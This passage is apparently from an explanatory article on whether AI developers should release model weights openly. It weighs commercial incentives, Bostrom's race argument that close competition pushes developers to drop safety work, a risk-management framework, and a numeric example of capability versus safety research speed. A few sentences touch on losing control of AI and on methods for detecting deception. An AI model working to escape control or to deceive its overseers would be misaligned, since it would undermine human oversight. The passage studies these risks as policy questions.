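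The model's other simplifications could favour either side. It leaves out any single event, such as a leak, that would give several groups a substitute at once. Its basic form also assumes that everyone can use an open release immediately, though Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3. The amount of harm a catastrophe would cause is an assumed input.

Commey also points out that commercial incentives can distort the choice in both directions. A closed developer keeps its subscription revenue even if secrecy protects nobody. An open developer may release too much, because it gains when its model becomes a standard or undercuts a rival's product, while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

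The analysis starts after the developer has finished its model, so it leaves out how the release affects the next model. If outsiders use the weights or the published methods to build more capable systems sooner, everyone also has less time to prepare for those systems.

### Is faster progress good?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before modern chatbots existed. He considered what a developer might share, including code, scientific results, data, capabilities, safety techniques and goals. He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use what already existed. He had doubts about openness once someone is close to building AI far more capable than people.

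Openness about code and science would probably make the race to build such a system closer. A leading developer that needs six months to make its system safe can do that work and still finish first if it is a year ahead. If it is only four months ahead, about the current gap between open and closed models, it would fall behind any rival that skipped the work. Bostrom worried that in a close race, a developer might be able to win only by leaving out every safety measure that causes delay.

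Openness can let more people work on safety and make it harder for a small group to take control of the technology, so he did not conclude that secrecy is always better. He thought sharing safety techniques and being open about goals were probably good in any case. His argument therefore supports publishing a method for detecting deception, for example, more than it supports publishing one for training a stronger model.

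Whether speed is good in itself also depends on whose interests count. People alive today may gain much from earlier AI, since some will otherwise die before it produces better medicine. If all future generations count equally, timing matters much less than avoiding catastrophe. For example, if a good future would last a million years, reaching it one year sooner adds one year, while raising the chance of losing it by 0.1 percentage points removes a thousand years on average.

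Supporters of openness reply that outside scrutiny is a form of safety work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that independent researchers can check a developer's claims against an open model and that some safety research requires the weights. Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but published research on what makes models refuse dangerous requests supports it. Tse and colleagues also recommend a wider margin of safety for open releases, because a developer can open a closed model later but can't reverse an open release.

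They leave out the risk of losing control of AI because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That may be true of any one model, but Bostrom is concerned that many releases together could change how fast developers move and how much time they can spend on safety.

Some supporters of open weights care more about preventing the concentration of power than about speeding up AI progress. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), calls preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. This argument would hold even if openness did not speed up progress at the frontier. But critics of corporate openness point out that free weights do not change who owns the chips and data centres.

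These differences explain why people can accept the same evidence of acceleration and draw opposite conclusions. For example, other developers were using DeepSeek's training method within weeks of its publication. People who expect the benefits of AI to outweigh its dangers will welcome this because it saved months of duplicated work, while those who think safety research is already behind will object that researchers now have months less to catch up.

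Progress in AI includes progress in safety, so the critic's conclusion depends on whether openness speeds up capability research or safety research more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability is 20 months away and the methods for controlling it are 24 months away, which leaves four months of danger. If openness speeds up only capability research, by 20 percent, the capability arrives after about 17 months and the dangerous period grows to more than seven months. If openness speeds up capability research by 10 percent and safety research by 30 percent, the period shrinks to about a week. No study of open releases has measured the two effects separately.

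A finding that open releases do not change how fast the frontier advances would not fully reassure someone who shares Bostrom's concern. Even a release that only helps followers catch up shortens the leader's lead, which reduces the time the leader can spend on safety without losing the race.
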